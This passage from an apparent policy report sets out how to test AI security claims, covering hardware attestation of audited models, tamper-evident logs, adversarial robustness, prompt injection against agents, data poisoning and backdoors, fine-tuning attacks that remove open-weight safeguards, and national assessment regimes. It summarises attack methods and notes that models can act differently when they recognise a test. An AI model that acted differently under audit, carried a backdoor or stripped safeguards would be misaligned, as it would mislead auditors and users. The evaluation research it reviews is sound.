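5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the expected software.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. For secret weights, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running them in a server program whose code is public. The program calculates the weights' hash and includes it in the signed statement. The verifier can trust that hash after reading the program's code, without seeing the weights.

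Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built *Attestable Audits* (a different system with a similar name), a prototype for evaluators and developers who don't trust each other. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test, both encrypted. A protected environment runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. Customers can later get proof that the model answering them is the one with that score. This would expose a company that gave auditors a more cautious model than it gives customers.

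The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, which required a compressed version of the Llama 3.1 8B model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, and the uncompressed one answered 58.9%. An attested score therefore applies only to the exact version tested, and a customer should check that the service runs that version.

Graphics chips (GPUs) with a protected mode reduce the overhead considerably. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues used one in *PAL\*M* (2026) to attest which model, test questions and score belong together. Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protected mode slows models down in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Both work for Confidential.ai, which would benefit from a low figure. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports how long one attestation takes.

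| Measurement | Hardware | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Ordinary processor | 2.2 times the cost of the same test without protection, and 48 times the cost on an unprotected GPU | Protected GPUs |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | NVIDIA H100 | 0.1% to 2.5% of the test's running time, or up to 11.2% if the questions stay on disk | The cost of the protected environment itself |
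| Asad and Grunseid | NVIDIA B200 | 1% to 3% lower output if well configured, 30% to 40% if not; 10% to 13% for training | The time for attestation |
| *EnclaveX* | NVIDIA H200 | About 1.2 seconds per attestation | The cost of running the model |

None of these measurements covers the whole overhead on a modern GPU. Together they suggest that a well-configured attested test would probably take less than 10% longer than an ordinary one, though the chips and models differ.

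Companies have started to sell attestation services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public list of the approved versions of the model, its standing instructions and the software that runs it. Customers can check the chip's attestation against that list.

Attestation can't show that a model behaves in use as it did in the test, because a model that recognises a test can behave differently with the same weights. Attestation also depends on the hardware. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chip designers have given up some resistance to physical attacks to keep protected environments fast, and a published attack called TEE.Fail exploits this. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

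This matters more for audits than for ordinary cloud customers. A hospital that rents a protected server mainly has to trust the cloud company's staff not to interfere with the chips. When a regulator checks an AI developer, the developer may own both the chips and the building. The regulator could ask for the test to run in a neutral data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that one flawed chip isn't enough to fake a result. However, a flaw in any of the chips could then leak the model.

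### Tests of tamper-evidence

The rule "logs must use a hash chain" is a process criterion, and an operator could meet it and still be able to rewrite the whole chain. An outcome criterion requires a tester to alter copies of the logs and check that verification fails.

| Claim | What the tester tries | Rule for passing | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the log | Edit, delete, swap and insert entries, cut off the end, and recalculate the whole chain | Verification rejects every altered copy and accepts the original | That the software recorded every event, and recorded it truthfully |
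| An outsider can detect a rewritten history | Get several past roots directly from the witness | The current log is consistent with all of them | What happened to entries before the witness received a root |
| This is the model the developer released | Change one byte, add a file, and sign a copy under another name | The software refuses to load any of the three | That the signing key was safe, and that the model is harmless |
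| The service runs the tested model | Substitute another model, and resend an old statement | Verification rejects both | That the hardware is sound, and that the model behaves as it did in the test |

The unaltered original must also pass verification, because otherwise a broken program that rejects every log would pass the test. The tester should use independent verification software, since the operator's own software could display "valid" for any log. When cutting off the end of a log, the tester should remove entries covered by the witness's latest root, because that root can't reveal the loss of newer ones. The criterion therefore needs a maximum delay between roots. A shop that issues 2,000 refunds a day, spread evenly, and sends its bank a root every hour leaves up to 83 refunds open to undetected changes.

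Without an independent record to check the log against, such as the bank's list of payments, the verdict on completeness should be "undecidable", with a note of which record would have settled it.

The tester should also find out whether anyone at the company runs these checks. The tester could alter an entry in a copy of the log that staff believe is real, and measure how long they take to notice. A company that verifies its log only after a dispute could discover that someone altered it a year earlier, and the backups that held the original entry may no longer exist.

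## Models that resist interference and tampering

A signature on a model file shows whether anyone has changed the file, but not how the model copes with hostile inputs or whether its safeguards would survive a change to the file. The Chinese principle of 2019 can be read as addressing either interference, which reaches a model through its inputs and surroundings, or tampering, which alters its training data, weights or safeguards.

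No system resists every attack, so a claim of resistance needs stated limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the problem to rating safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies an adversary, a budget and a result, and does not cover longer attacks. A claim about an AI system also needs to specify how well the system must still do its ordinary work, because a model that answers every question with nonsense is very hard to misuse but also useless.

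With invented numbers, such claims could look like this:

| System | Adversary | Budget | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that reads road signs | Someone who can alter the picture but not the model | Changes up to a stated size | The camera reads 90% of signs correctly |
| Refund agent | A customer who hides instructions in messages | 1,000 attempts | No payment above €500 without approval, and correct handling of 95% of honest claims |
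| Model with public weights | Someone who retrains it on rented computers | $10,000 of computing | The model answers at most 5% of dangerous requests, and loses at most two points on ordinary tests when the developer adds the safeguard |

### Adversarial inputs

An *adversarial input* is an input that somebody has altered to make a model fail. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to see, yet the model confuses one object with another. Fog and sensor noise also disturb pictures, but they aren't designed to exploit the model's weak points, so a camera system that does well in a thousand foggy scenes could still fail when somebody deliberately alters its input.

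To measure robustness against such a person, a tester runs a program that searches for harmful changes within the budget and counts how often it succeeds. The result depends on how good the program is. Suppose a weak program fools a model on 50 of 1,000 pictures, and a better one fools it on 600 without making larger changes. The tester would report 95% robustness after the first test and 40% after the second. The test can only set an upper limit on robustness, since a still better program might lower the figure again.

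*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts that many proposed defences seemed to work until other researchers tried stronger attacks. A robustness figure is therefore almost useless unless the report names the attack and states how much effort went into it.

### A guarantee that no attack can break

Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds against every attack within a stated distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Their method, *randomised smoothing*, works in four steps:

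1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the model classify every copy.
3. Give the most common class as the answer.
4. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.

If p is above one half, no change to the picture smaller than the radius R can alter the answer, where

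R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it gives 2.326, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. With a noise level of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. (The full formula also uses an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. This version assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability.)

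In the worst case consistent with the counts, a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that the model assigns to the top class from the rest. If 99% of the copies lie on one side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the original picture. If an attacker moves the picture less than that, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the same side, so the majority answer doesn't change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

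To find the distance between two pictures, a tester squares the change in each pixel value, adds the squares and takes the square root. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, change 100 pixels by about a tenth of the full range each, or change 1,000 pixels by about 3% each. A radius of 1.16 allows slightly larger changes, but none as large as a sticker on a road sign. A sticker that changes 5,000 pixels by half the range each gives a distance of about 35.

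The guarantee also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, and a buyer who wants a larger guaranteed distance has to accept more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues tested the system on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly at a noise level of 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. At a noise level of 0.5, 37% of the photographs had an answer that was both correct and guaranteed up to a distance of 1.0.

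Even if the model assigns every noisy copy to the same class, a tester needs 688 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per photograph. In everyday use the system can answer from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, but it gave no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause close votes, so a test for a car's camera should count each unanswered photograph as a failure.

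### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Smoothing suits a model that sorts pictures into fixed classes. A language model writes text, so there is no short list of answers from which to pick the most common one across a thousand noisy copies of the input. A small edit can also reverse the meaning of text, as adding "not" to an instruction does. And an attacker who writes to an agent has no reason to stay close to an existing message. Researchers have built guarantees for some limited changes to text, such as replacing a few words with synonyms, but these don't help when the attacker can write anything.

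The main form of interference with agents is *injection*, in which somebody places instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The online shop's refund agent has to read customers' messages, so the shop can't keep strangers' text away from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting with contributors from 13 countries, lists defences against injection among the most urgent research tasks for agents. It also describes concerns about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of agents.

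Published defences have often failed against attacks adapted to them, as early defences for image models did. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities reported on 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

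Even a low attack success rate may be too high, because an attacker can try again. If an agent resists each attempt 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A claim that "the agent resists 99% of injections" therefore needs to include a limit on the number of attempts, and the operator needs a way to enforce that limit, for example by blocking a customer after the third suspicious message.

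A shop can get a firmer guarantee from software outside the model. If the payment system rejects every order above €500 that lacks an employee's approval, no hidden instruction to the agent can produce a €4,800 refund without that approval. A tester can check this rule without knowing anything about the model, by sending orders directly to the payment system. But the rule doesn't block smaller refunds, so an attacker could still get the agent to issue a hundred refunds of €50.

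As in the paired refusal tests for chatbots, the tester should mix hostile messages with ordinary ones and set a limit for each kind of failure.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker can tamper with a model by changing its training data, without access to the finished model. This is *data poisoning*, and it can create a backdoor with a hidden trigger. TC260 extends the idea to data that a system uses after its release, including knowledge bases, web sources and an agent's memory.

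An agent's memory makes interference and tampering harder to tell apart. An attacker's instruction on a web page is an input, but if the agent saves it as a note and acts on the note a week later, the attacker has changed the system itself. A tester who checks only the agent's next reply would miss this, so the tester should also run ordinary tasks some days later and inspect what the agent has stored.

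In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which made a model produce gibberish, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

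Rules that require a minimum percentage of clean data are unlikely to catch a small number of poisoned documents. If 250 poisoned documents sit in a collection of a billion, a tester who draws 1,000 at random has a 0.025% chance of seeing any of them. The collection would pass almost any sampling test, including those in the Chinese standards. Checks on where documents came from offer more protection, because they can exclude sources that strangers can edit.

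Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in their own models and found that the usual safety training left them in place. So evidence that a model went through such training doesn't establish that it has no backdoor.

A better test than the record check in GB/T 45654-2025 would measure how well a developer's detection method works. An independent team could plant backdoors in 20 copies of a model, mix them with 20 clean copies and ask the developer to identify which are which. If the method finds all 20 backdoored copies and flags no clean ones, the team can say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 86% of backdoors of the kinds planted. The result wouldn't apply to kinds the team didn't think of.

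Smoothing offers a guarantee against one narrow form of poisoning. Many classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam". *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the method of Cohen and colleagues to attackers who change some of these labels. The budget is then a number of labels instead of a distance between pictures. The guarantee covers only changed labels, not added documents like those in the 2025 experiment.

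### A safeguard that did not last

Users of an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, can leave out any filter or monitor around it. The only safeguards that travel with the model are those in its weights, and until recently a few steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove them. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented TAR, a method meant to make a model's safeguards resist tampering. It simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the tampering fails. The adversary they considered has full access to the weights but limited computing, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. They excluded anyone willing to spend a large share of what the original training cost, since such a person could train a model without safeguards from scratch.

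The test of hazardous knowledge was a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for it without being dangerous themselves. Random guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 70.5% without the safeguard and 28.1% with it. After up to 26 kinds of tampering, the average was 35.2%, while with four other safeguards the score rose back above 61%. The safeguard also lowered the model's score on general knowledge outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%, a large loss for a commercial product.

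The 35.2% figure is an average over many tampering attempts. A real attacker would keep only the best result, so a security claim should rest on the worst case.

To look for that worst case, Qi and colleagues took the protected model released by TAR's developers and repeated three of the original tests five times each, changing only the random element. In all three, the highest-scoring run brought the score back above 60%, close to the level of the unprotected model. They did the same with RepNoise, another safeguard, whose developers had switched off the random ordering of the data in their tests. In some settings, the worst of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. The original figures were accurate, since the researchers could reproduce them, but they reflected only one random outcome.

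An early version of TAR still had biosecurity knowledge that could be drawn out without tampering. When Qi and colleagues asked it the same biosecurity questions in the usual chat format and read its full answers, its score rose from about 25% to more than 45%. The developers released a second version without this weakness, but it often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?".

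The damage to ordinary abilities was also greater than the original tests had suggested. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 74.4% without TAR and 4.8% with the second version. Its score on programming tasks fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, with the rate on one set rising from 22.2% to 32.2%. A pass mark that covered only hazardous knowledge and one general test would not have reflected any of these changes.

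### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning hazardous knowledge by filtering their training data. Working at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A second version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classification model that could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

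They had to fix the test before using it. Always choosing the longest answer to the biosecurity questions scores 46%, so a model could appear to have dangerous knowledge when it was only good at guessing on multiple-choice exams. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

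The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The protection also survived harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles, which quickly weakened a competing safeguard, *circuit breaking*. This matters to a hospital or bank that adapts a model to its own documents and could otherwise weaken its safeguards by accident.

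The budget looks smaller in money than in steps. The tampering took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the likely cost at around $200. The post also notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the cost grows with model size. A regulator would therefore learn little from a rating in steps, and a rating in dollars would need a date because computing gets cheaper.

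Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about it. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the extra danger may be small.

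Filtering training data probably works best for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. A model can write a threatening letter without such knowledge, and removing every example of cruelty or deceit from its training data would leave it unable to discuss most novels.

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Until 2026, teams that proposed safeguards mostly chose their own tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common set of tests. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each combination and keeping the most harmful result. A program scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied.

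A tampering attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this rule, an attempt could count even if it left a model that agrees to every request but can no longer do much. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers removed the rule.

All 21 models failed, including the five with special protection. At least one kind of tampering pushed each model's harm score above 0.74. A smaller trial with two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results to the small models. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but before any tampering the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the same model without it.

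Hossain and colleagues then limited one kind of tampering to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful material in the data, and tuned two safeguards against it. One of these, Booster, cut the harm score of a model called Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but cut a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. At full strength, the same kind of tampering raised the score to at least 0.82 in every case. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that Booster protects this Qwen model against a small and mostly accidental change. That protection is useful, but the claim would be false for the Llama model or for a determined attacker.

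*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured 11 models every 100 steps during 500 steps of tampering. A safeguard that fails at step 400 is better than one that fails at step 50, but testing only at the end would not show the difference. At each point, the paper multiplied safety (the share of hazardous questions the model gets wrong) by ability (its average score on three general tests), then combined the products over the whole run.

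Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini scored highest, at 0.358, though it had no special protection against tampering. A Llama model with a safeguard called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for a similar model without one. With only 100 questions per test, that gap is too small to show that the safeguard helped. TAR came last with 0.145. Its safety figure was 0.917, which implies it got about 8% of the hazardous questions right. Guessing would get 25% right, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

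A single score that combines safety and ability is useful for ranking models but unsuitable as a pass mark. Multiplying the two gives 0.32 both for a model with safety of 0.8 and ability of 0.4 and for one with safety of 0.5 and ability of 0.64, although the second retains far more of the knowledge the safeguard was supposed to remove. A regulator would need separate minimums for safety and ability.

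Both benchmarks concentrate on fine-tuning, although Hossain and colleagues included one attack on a model's internal signals. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper-resistance. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with much less effort, without changing its weights. A tamper-resistance rating should therefore cover the easiest known way to get the forbidden result.

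### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. This list covers more than the Chinese principle because it includes both interference and tampering, but the article sets no minimum for any item on it.

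Instead, the provider has to declare a level. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 13 requires them to also state the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. If the instructions for a road-sign camera state 90% accuracy under changes up to a distance of 1.0, anyone with the right equipment can try to disprove that claim. But a provider could also declare a very low level, or describe robustness in terms that nobody can test, and it is unclear from Article 15 alone whether that would be "appropriate". Under the same article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help.

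The US standards agency, NIST, published the current version of its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST AI 100-2, in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen. It covers evasion (adversarial inputs), poisoning, privacy attacks, and injection through material that a model reads. The document is voluntary and sets no levels. It gives testers agreed terms for describing an adversary, so that "someone with full knowledge of the model who can change only its inputs" means the same thing in two laboratories.

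EN 304 223, a baseline AI security standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets out 13 principles covering a system from design to end of life. Many of its provisions are specific enough to check. For example, developers have to test models for security before release and publish hashes of the model components they share so that others can verify them. These are mostly process criteria. A tester can confirm that a developer ran security tests, but the standard doesn't specify how many attacks the model had to withstand.

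None of the three documents states a measurable level of resistance. The taxonomy helps to describe the adversary, the ETSI standard requires a test, and the AI Act requires the provider to publish a result. None of them sets an attack budget, so two providers can both declare "resistant to data poisoning" even if one test involved a thousand times more effort than the other.

### Can a model with public weights comply?

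Tamirisa and colleagues saw TAR as proof that progress on open-weight safeguards is possible, and hoped it would give regulators a useful tool. The forum post expresses doubt that safeguards can keep up. The evidence since 2024 supports that doubt for refusals, since nobody has yet shown a safeguard that makes an open-weight model keep refusing harmful requests after a competent person has spent a day retraining it. The optimists have a better case on specialised knowledge because of the results with filtered data. Casper and Mindermann call careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

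An open-weight model can't meet a requirement simply to be "tamper-resistant", because its users can try to change it and some will succeed. It could meet a narrower requirement, such as that $1,000 of retraining doesn't raise its score on a specified set of biosecurity questions above a specified level. Qi and colleagues ask developers to make claims of this kind and to name the modifications they tested.

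Developers of closed models find the requirement easier to meet, but mainly because they restrict access to the weights. If someone steals the weights, the safeguards inside them are probably no more durable than those of an open model. Qi and colleagues note that customers can also remove safeguards through the paid fine-tuning services that some companies offer for closed models. A claim that a closed model resists tampering is therefore mostly a claim about access control, and a tester should examine those controls and any fine-tuning service as well as the model.

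A regulator could also ask what a model can do once its safeguards fail, instead of whether they hold. The developer would remove the safeguards from its own model, measure what the model can then do, and publish the model only if the result is acceptable. This has to happen before release because nobody can recall copies of a published model. Since the safeguards are already gone when the test begins, testers don't have to keep searching for stronger attacks. Casper and Mindermann recommend testing of this kind, including deliberately retraining the model for harm. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models were doing it, and noted that Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous abilities when it evaluated its Llama models.

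For a very capable model, the result may not be acceptable, in which case the developer has to keep the weights closed or leave the dangerous knowledge out. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so developers will face this choice more often.

Keeping weights closed also makes the other properties in the Chinese principle harder to achieve, above all auditability. Anyone can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer, repeat another auditor's test on exactly the same version and publish the result. For example, TAR's developers published their protected model, and within months Qi and colleagues had found that TAR gave it little protection. If a company claimed the same protection for a closed model, outsiders could check the claim only with the company's permission. O'Brien and colleagues add that openness helps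 research and keeps power over AI from concentrating in a few companies.

A rule that demands both auditability and tamper-resistance, without limits on either, therefore gives developers reason both to publish a model's weights and to withhold them. Its drafters could avoid this conflict by basing the requirements on how much harm a model could do without its safeguards. If it could do little harm, it needs no tamper-resistance, and its developer can publish the weights for anyone to audit. If it could do serious harm, the developer would have to keep the weights secure and give independent auditors access to them on its own premises.

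## Building the capacity for security assessment

Requiring that a model be examined before release works only if someone is able to examine it. An assessment capability has six parts: legal authority to demand a test and act on the result, trained staff, access to the model, a set of tests, secure computers to run them on, and a procedure for remedying the problems found. Even excellent testers can't stop a company from releasing a model with a dangerous fault if their agency has no legal authority. An agency that has full authority but only three testers will probably approve most models on the documents alone.

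### Which services must file in China

China's rules for generative AI, issued in July 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, these are chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Some industry insiders reported that officials read the quoted phrase broadly and sometimes applied it to products meant only for businesses.

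Providers may have to make two separate filings. The older one, for algorithms, began with rules on recommendation systems in March 2022 and expanded to synthetic media in January 2023, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Under the 2022 rules, a provider files within ten working days of starting the service, and the law firm described this filing as largely a formality. The newer filing, for large models, comes before launch, and officials test the model as part of the process.

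If an application only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its provider registers with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration and doesn't have to submit a security assessment report.

### From application to filing number

The city government's guide for companies in Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the large-model filing in six steps:

1. The provider contacts the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration and gets the form.
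2. It prepares its documents, including the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. It assesses the model itself, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the provider revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again. If it passes, they send the application to the national office.
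6. National officials review the documents again and carry out a technical review. A service that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails has to start over.

The provider has to supply test accounts both with and without its content filters. Testers can then tell whether the model itself refuses a request or a filter blocks the answer afterwards. This matters because anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the filters.

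Researchers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that lawyers had observed many companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, by contrast, found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which made the process more like licensing. The Guangzhou procedure supports Sheehan's reading. Bit Wise's sources also contradicted each other on whether provincial offices test models or only forward documents, and the procedure shows that they do test models, at least in Guangdong.

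By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Officials accepted 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day.

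These figures measure the system's output, but not how demanding it is. The regulator publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, though some may do this for a long time. If the regulator published how many rounds each service needed and the most common reasons services were sent back, outsiders could judge whether the tests find anything.

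### What the Cybersecurity Law adds

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes 14 articles of amendments, which raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties and added an article on AI. The new Article 20 commits the state to strengthening "risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision", in the translation quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone.

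Article 20 gives the government a task but sets no new test for companies. Companies still have the law's general duties, such as keeping network logs for at least six months. The detailed duties to assess and file AI services remain in lower-level regulations. A dedicated AI law could change this, and in July 2026 China's main planning agency called for faster work on one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

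### Political content and technical security

GB/T 45654-2025, the standard that supports the filing, lists 31 risks, all concerning the content of training data or answers. Eight come under "socialist core values", nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are violations of other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services. None concerns stolen weights, hidden backdoors or hijacked agents.

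The standard's minimum sizes for test materials prioritize core values and discrimination. Of the 1,130 test questions it assigns to particular risks, 850 (75%) cover these two categories. A provider's list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords must include at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other 14 risks.

However, "core values" covers more than politics. Three of the eight risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The others include terrorism, pornography and the promotion of violence, which many governments would also list. Industry accounts of the officials' own tests are better evidence that political control comes first. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content security would be central to those tests, although the regulator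 doesn't publish what it tests and the interviews are more than two years old.

Technical security gets much less testing. The reference method calls for judgements on at least 2,600 answers across the human and software checks and both refusal tests. Providers must also audit their software components, monitor for hostile inputs and inspect for backdoors, but the tester checks these duties only by reading plans, logs and records. None of these checks requires anyone to attack the model. Bit Wise similarly criticises the 2024 draft in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* because its question tests include no deliberate attempt to talk the model out of a refusal. The drafters had also dropped an instruction in TC260's earlier document for developers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons.

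NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often demand higher scores than the published standard does. The company recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions where the standard requires 2,000, and a refusal rate of 97% where the standard requires 95%. Stricter tests may well be better, but the same model could pass in one province and fail in another if their thresholds differ.

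By contrast, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the state-owned operator China Mobile, defines 55 measures for agents, most of them technical. Each is a pass rate, the share of test cases an agent handles safely, and a late response counts as a failure. To test the emergency stop, for example, the tester orders a shutdown and checks for processes still running. The measures for traceability and supervision are also outcome criteria. For traceability, the tester retrieves the logs of a staged attack. For supervision, the tester triggers a large transfer and checks whether the agent hands control to a person.

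### Two Chinese benchmarks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run a safety benchmark with more than 30 other organisations. Its report *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026) describes over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. A separate part tests models that write software, with over 15,000 items in nine programming languages. CAICT reorganised the benchmark in 2025 around content, protection, applications, usage scenarios and frontier risks, so it now covers much more than forbidden topics. In CAICT's own tests, more than 10% of outputs from language models contained made-up information, as did more than 30% of outputs from models that also handle images.

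CAICT acknowledges that Chinese organisations haven't agreed on methods, datasets or measures for such work, so their scores can hardly be compared. Companies also differ greatly in their ability to test their own models.

In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began work on another benchmark, saying existing frameworks didn't meet the need. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. These are probably the same risks as in GB/T 45654-2025, which has the same numbers and which the centre helped draft. The method differs, because the centre plans automated stress tests and attempts to bypass safeguards.

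The centre invited companies to help build the benchmark. Companies know how their systems fail, so they could propose categories and methods, but the centre's staff should write the final questions.

### Government testers in Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government gave it no power to demand a model or block a release, so it has depended on agreements with developers. According to CAICT, 20 developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by September 2025. These are voluntary promises from a 2024 summit, and they include testing before release. The institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, so another laboratory can repeat a test with the same tools.

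The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. CAISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI has a mandate to support American industry, so others have reason to repeat the test, which anyone can do because DeepSeek's weights are public.

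In January 2026 NIST released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. It covers three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass marks. It is useful because it makes results comparable. If two laboratories report the exact model version, the settings, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty, they can find out why their scores differ.

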